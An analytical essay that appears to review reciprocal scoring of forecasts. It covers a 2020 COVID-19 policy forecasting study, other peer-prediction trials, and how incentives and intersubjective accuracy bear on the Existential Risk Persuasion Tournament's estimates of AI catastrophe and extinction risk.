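Study 2 took place in August 2020, almost a year before Study 1, and used the recommended two-team procedure. Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records and gave them two weeks to forecast. For the first four days the forecasters worked alone. After that they could see their own team's forecasts and argue on its message board.

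The forecasters first gave baseline forecasts of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and in 2021. They then estimated 2020 deaths under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies, assuming the government adopted that policy or bundle immediately. To save work, they made the same estimates for 2021 with only three policies and the two bundles.

The two teams ranked the 13 options in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). A bundle of a federal mask mandate, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order came first, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine came last. The forecasters expected the bundle to prevent about 48,000 deaths in 2020. Their separate forecasts for its three parts added up to about 65,000, so they evidently thought the effects would overlap.

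The sizes of the effects are less certain than their ranking. The benefit of a mask mandate is 20,750 lives saved in one of the paper's tables, but subtracting the median forecasts in another gives 30,000. For the vaccine prize, the corresponding figures are zero and 15,000.

Karger and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the method produces stable rankings, and it does show that two teams can reach similar answers without talking. But the prize rewards agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The questions also made some agreement likely, since a bundle should normally save at least as many lives as any of its parts. Both teams could also read the same epidemiological models and news stories. Since no third team worked under a different payment rule, we can't tell how much of the agreement was due to reciprocal scoring.

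The two baseline questions eventually resolved. The forecasters' median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the true figure was just under 379,000, an unremarkable miss for a single question. Karger and colleagues describe the outcome as close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, but the 75th percentile in their appendix is 333,000 and the 95th is 450,000, which would put the outcome nearer the 83rd.

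The forecast for 2021 was much worse. The median was 110,212 deaths, and the forecasters saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September the count had already reached about 317,000. Although the forecasters had agreed on the policies, as a group they were wrong about the epidemic. If the other team's median was close to 110,000, a forecaster who had predicted 317,000 would have lost the bonus to colleagues who were off by a factor of three.

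These errors do not show that reciprocal scoring makes forecasts worse. Both questions concern the same epidemic, and Karger and colleagues point out that the forecasts for 2020 were similar to other projections made in late September. Forecasters paid for accuracy might have missed by just as much. The policy ranking could still be correct, because underestimating the epidemic would shrink every policy's expected benefit without necessarily changing the order of the policies.

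Karger and colleagues checked the forecasters' ranking against later research on similar policies. A study of 114 European regions by Sharma and colleagues found that banning gatherings of more than 30 people was among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. Later studies also found only weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had ranked near the bottom. But the forecasters considered a stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several later studies found relatively weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because the order they asked about was stricter than most American ones. That may be right, but such differences in definition would also make the matches weaker evidence that the ranking was accurate.

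### What the forecasters admitted

After the tournament, 19 of the 21 remaining participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average gap between belief and report at 15%.

The survey also asked why people had departed from their beliefs, and they could give more than one reason.

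- Seven had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate.
- Five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would answer.
- Four suspected that the other team was biased in a particular direction.
- Three thought they might have information that the other team lacked.

These are close to the problems the theory predicts, and they appeared among experienced forecasters who had message boards for sharing evidence. The first reason is especially awkward because team discussion, which is supposed to spread private information, also shows each member a number to copy.

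On a baseline of 280,000 deaths, the 15% gap is 42,000 deaths, which is more than the number of lives the forecasters expected any single policy to save, though Karger and colleagues call the gap minimal. Someone who shaded the baseline and policy forecasts by the same proportion would still have given nearly the right difference between them, so the damage to the ranking may have been small. Nobody can check this, because the single-forecast design left no record of what the seven really believed. Self-reports may also understate the problem, since people who value their reputation for careful forecasting may be reluctant to admit gaming a tournament, even anonymously.

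### Other trials and why they disagree

In *Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (2025), as Lehmann reports, Atanasov and colleagues compared ways of scoring forecasts of unlikely events. Proxy scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than offering no incentive, and did about as well as the Brier score. This is encouraging for forecasting catastrophic risks, where the probabilities are low. But the experiment didn't test two teams predicting each other's forecasts. Karger and Tetlock, two of the inventors of reciprocal scoring, also co-wrote the paper.

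A trial by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, also described by Lehmann, shows more directly how such payments might help. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could draw a marble as a clue if they first did an extra, unpaid task. People betting on the true answer did the most extra tasks. People betting on one another's answers did fewer, but more than those on flat pay, and the extra work led to better guesses. However, a very similar scheme had no effect on honesty in a separate study.

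Other results are harder to interpret. Court and colleagues paid people according to how close their forecasts of Australian box-office revenues came to the median forecast. Participants beat random guessing, but were much more accurate on other questions where the researchers compared their answers with the outcomes. Lehmann notes that those questions may have been easier. In an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, markets that settled on their own closing price were as accurate as ordinary prediction markets. But many participants failed the comprehension check, so they may not have understood how the two kinds of market differed. A similar misunderstanding could also explain the lack of a difference in Study 1.

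The clearest negative result comes from a game that Gao and colleagues ran in 2014. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that the workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than when their pay depended on one another's reports. In Study 1, by contrast, people paid for matching a panel were more accurate than people paid a flat fee.

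The most likely explanation is the effort an honest answer required. Gao's workers only had to pass on a signal, so they had no research to skip under a flat fee. In Study 1, a good answer took research, and people on flat pay had little reason to do much. Payments for matching can improve accuracy by encouraging work, even if they also encourage some dishonesty, but when there is no work to encourage they can only do harm.

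Opportunities to coordinate also differed. Gao's workers played repeatedly and could see what each of the four possible combinations of reports would pay. The members of the public in Study 1 answered once and received no feedback before finishing. Their target was the superforecasters' median, which they could not have changed even by all agreeing to report the same number.

A long tournament between skilled teams has features of both experiments. Good answers take a lot of work, so the prize can encourage effort. But as in Study 2, the forecasters have time to learn what their colleagues think, and each team's answers become the other team's target.

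## Use in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) followed a plan that Karger and colleagues published in March 2022, three months before the tournament began. They proposed extending reciprocal scoring from forecasts to the questions, explanations and policies at issue in debates about existential risk.

### The 2022 proposal

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call scores against actual outcomes the gold standard, and scores for predicting other people's judgements the silver standard. They suggest trusting silver-standard scores only if the scores make estimates less erratic, reduce a systematic bias or help to predict something that can be checked. Besides pairing each long-run question with a question about the other team's median, they proposed three uses.

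One was to choose better questions. A team draws a tree that links an early event to a distant one, and a panel of superforecasters estimates the probabilities on each branch. In the report's illustration, the early event is an AI system scoring above 70% on a test of software engineering by 2030. If that happens, the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, and otherwise it is 10%. A tree that starts with the Red Sox winning the World Series gives 15% either way. Leaving aside a small constant, the score for an early event A and a later event X is

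Evidence Ratio = |mean *p*(X given A) − mean *p*(X given not A)| / (average standard deviation within the two branches).

If forecasts within each branch had a standard deviation of 10 points, the software question would score 3.5 and the baseball question zero. But the ratio also rises when panel members agree, so a panel that shares a mistaken theory would give a useless question a high score.

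Explanations face a stricter test, which is how much they improve a reader's Brier score. If reading an argument moves a forecaster from *p* to *p* + *Δ* and the outcome is *y*, the argument scores (*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + *Δ* − *y*)². An argument that raises a forecast from 20% to 40% scores 0.28 if the event happens and −0.12 if it doesn't. This rewards people who inform their opponents over people who merely persuade them, but it requires knowing the outcome, so it can't be used to score arguments about 2100.

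The plan for policies was much like Study 2. Karger and colleagues concede that teams may agree because they share misconceptions, and that this problem is worse for policies than for explanations, which organisers can check against outcomes.

### Stages and payments

The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, took its name from the 2022 scheme for scoring explanations. About 500 people applied. Ezra Karger described the tournament, which had four stages, in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

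1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, and members revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

At every stage the forecasters also explained their numbers, writing more than five million words in all. Everyone answered the central questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

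For the short-run questions, the organisers put money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. This wouldn't work for questions about 2100, so each forecaster gave three answers to the long-run questions about existential risk: their own belief, a prediction of what superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what experts in the field would say. The organisers paid for the two predictions but not for the belief. Hadshar reports that they also gave prizes for good written explanations.

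Besides the number of answers, the XPT differed from the 2021 procedure in how much contact forecasters had with the people they were predicting. In 2021, two teams that never communicated predicted each other's forecasts. In the XPT, superforecasters predicted the median forecasts of both their own group and the experts, and by the third stage they were debating members of both groups. A forecaster could therefore learn a good deal about the target by getting to know the people whose forecasts determined it.

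Karger defends the payments by pointing to whose views participants are asked to predict. Someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complicated subject might just say 50%, he says, because they would expect that answer. Someone paid to predict the views of accurate forecasters or specialists has to consider what those people know. He cites Study 1 as evidence that this improves accuracy, but agrees that the method needs much more research, which he gives as a reason for also collecting beliefs without payment.

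Participants complained that some fellow forecasters put in little effort or were not very open-minded. Karger replies that critics can say this about any study that asks busy experts for their opinions, and that the XPT engaged its forecasters more than earlier studies of the same subjects did.

### What the published AI figures are

The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports for 2100. A catastrophe means that AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The "best predictors" are the 20% of each group who most accurately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say.

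| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best predictors among AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The numbers in the table are participants' own beliefs. Karger says that these were unincentivised and that the tournament's main report focuses on them. Payment depended on a different set of answers. So it is misleading when Hadshar writes that reciprocal scoring incentivised the XPT's long-run forecasts and calls them the first incentivised public forecasts from superforecasters on existential risk from AI.

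The payments may still have improved forecasters' beliefs indirectly, since reading to predict the experts also informs a forecaster's own view, and the prizes for explanations rewarded careful reasoning. But the quickest way to predict a group's median may be to study the group rather than the risk. And because the tournament did not pay for forecasters' own beliefs, someone who wanted governments to act on AI, or who thought the topic silly, could exaggerate those beliefs without reducing their payment.

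After four months of argument, the experts' median probability of AI extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. This gap is not evidence against the objection that reciprocal scoring manufactures consensus, because the objection concerns answers that are paid for matching a panel, and nobody earned money for bringing their own belief closer to the other group's. At most, the gap shows that people can spend months predicting one another's views without adopting them.

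### Do better predictors of opinion give lower estimates?

In the XPT, participants with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who were better at predicting others' forecasts, thought the risks were lower. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to take their low estimates seriously.

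A more mundane explanation is that people assume others think roughly as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction risk was 0.38%. Suppose every forecaster predicts that median by giving their own estimate of the risk. Someone who believes 0.01% misses by 0.37 percentage points, and someone who believes 10% misses by 9.62. The second error is 26 times as large, even though neither forecaster has any insight into what other people think.

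The assumption can be less crude. If both forecasters move halfway from their own view towards the true median, both errors halve and their ratio stays the same. The advantage exists because probabilities can't fall below zero. A forecaster can underestimate a median of 0.38% by at most 0.38 percentage points, but can overestimate it by almost 100.

The size of this advantage depends on how the organiser measures a miss.

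| Measure of distance from a median of 0.38% | Forecaster at 0.01% | Forecaster at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 0.37 points | 9.62 points |
| Squared distance | 0.000014 | 0.0093 |
| Logarithmic score, with the median in place of the outcome | 0.010 | 0.089 |
| Ratio | 38 times too low | 26 times too high |

Squared distance, which the 2021 procedure uses, makes the forecaster at 10% look nearly 700 times worse than the one at 0.01%. The logarithmic scoring that Karger and colleagues recommended in 2022 cuts this to about nine times. Only ratios remove the lower forecaster's advantage, and they slightly favour the forecaster at 10%. Against the experts' median of 3%, ratios would strongly favour the forecaster at 10%, who would be about three times too high, while the other would be 300 times too low.

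Hadshar summarizes the finding without giving a scale for the errors or mentioning any adjustment for forecasters' own beliefs, so the summary does not answer the objection.

The published figures suggest a test. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. An expert who puts the risk at 32% and assumes others agree will be far above both medians, and will do worse overall than an expert who does the same at 1.1%, on any of these scales. Projection alone could therefore explain the result among experts. Among superforecasters the scale matters more. Someone at 0.4% is 2.5 times too low for the superforecasters' median and 15 times too low for the experts', while someone at 7% is seven times too high for the first and almost exactly right for the second. If the organisers measured errors as ratios and weighted both targets equally, projection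 would favour the superforecaster at 7%. If the low forecasters still did better, that would be evidence that they understood other people's views. This is only an illustration, because the rankings cover many questions, but the calculation would be easy to do for all of them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Their own long-range forecasts were also unusually extreme, but their short-range ones were not. The paper's explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result.

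That may be right, but projection would also lead anyone with a high estimate to overestimate others' forecasts. It would lead sceptics to underestimate them, and those errors are hard to see on an ordinary percentage scale. A fair comparison would require checking whether the worried forecasters were wrong by a larger factor than the sceptics. Even if they were, that would show that they misjudged their colleagues, but not necessarily that they misjudged AI.

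Superforecasters also scored better than experts at predicting others' forecasts. Hadshar reports that this advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, as the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests this is because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Experts might likewise have been expected to predict their own colleagues better than superforecasters did. Perhaps superforecasters paid closer attention to the experts' views, or perhaps expert opinion was so spread out that an expert's own view was a poor guide to the median.

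### Does skill at predicting people carry over to events?

Even if the link between intersubjective accuracy and low estimates is real, it supports those estimates only if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. Hadshar writes that there is evidence of this correlation for short-range forecasts, but warns that it may not extend to long-range ones.

The 2022 report makes a similar claim and credits it to the 2021 paper. But in that paper Karger and colleagues mainly compared payment rules, which doesn't establish that the people best at predicting a panel are also best at predicting events. The meta-prediction results in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* support the claim more directly.

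Some of that correlation is automatic, because when a panel is accurate, anyone close to its median is also close to the truth. A strong correlation in Study 1 was therefore unsurprising, but it would be weak evidence about questions where the panel may be badly wrong.

Such errors are likely with tiny probabilities. Karger says researchers don't yet know how to elicit them well, and he demonstrated the difficulty during the interview. Luisa Rodriguez, the host, first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she moved to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. If most forecasters misjudge tiny probabilities in the same direction, they can predict one another's forecasts very well and still be wrong.

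In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's forecasts against the outcomes of the 38 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of XPT participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

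The institute found that the correlations between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. This poses a difficulty for using intersubjective accuracy as a sign of general forecasting skill, since the people with the lowest risk estimates should then have been somewhat more accurate on the short-run questions too. But the result does not rule out that use, because two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other, unless the squares of their correlations with the third add up to more than one. Many of the 38 questions also concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which are not good at separating skilled forecasters from the rest.

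Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

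So the group that was better at predicting opinion was worse at predicting AI. These four results all reflect the same surprise, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, and faster progress on benchmarks does not by itself mean a higher chance of extinction. Experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts seem to have expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

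The Olympiad question also shows how reciprocal scoring would have penalised a forecaster who saw the change coming. The organisers scored such short-run questions against outcomes, but suppose they had used a superforecaster median of 2.3% instead. A forecaster who believed the probability was 50% would have received a penalty of 0.228 for reporting that belief and none for reporting 2.3%. Under the Brier score, the penalties would have been 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.955 for reporting 2.3%. As with the COVID-19 teams, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded forecasters for sharing a mistake.

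### A follow-up on AI

Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris about a later project that brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Their estimates barely moved, although Karger believes that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments.

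This weakens the suggestion that low estimates come from understanding opponents better. If that were so, the worried forecasters should have lowered their estimates as they came to understand the sceptics. One could reply that both sides had taken their positions long before the project began, or that 100 hours is too little, but Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

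The project also tried the approach behind the conditional trees of 2022, looking for short-run questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long run. The participants' best question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030. The next large batch of XPT questions resolves that year, which will let the institute check whether forecasting skill over five to eight years goes with particular views on existential risk. By the participants' own estimates, though, most of the disagreement about AI will remain.
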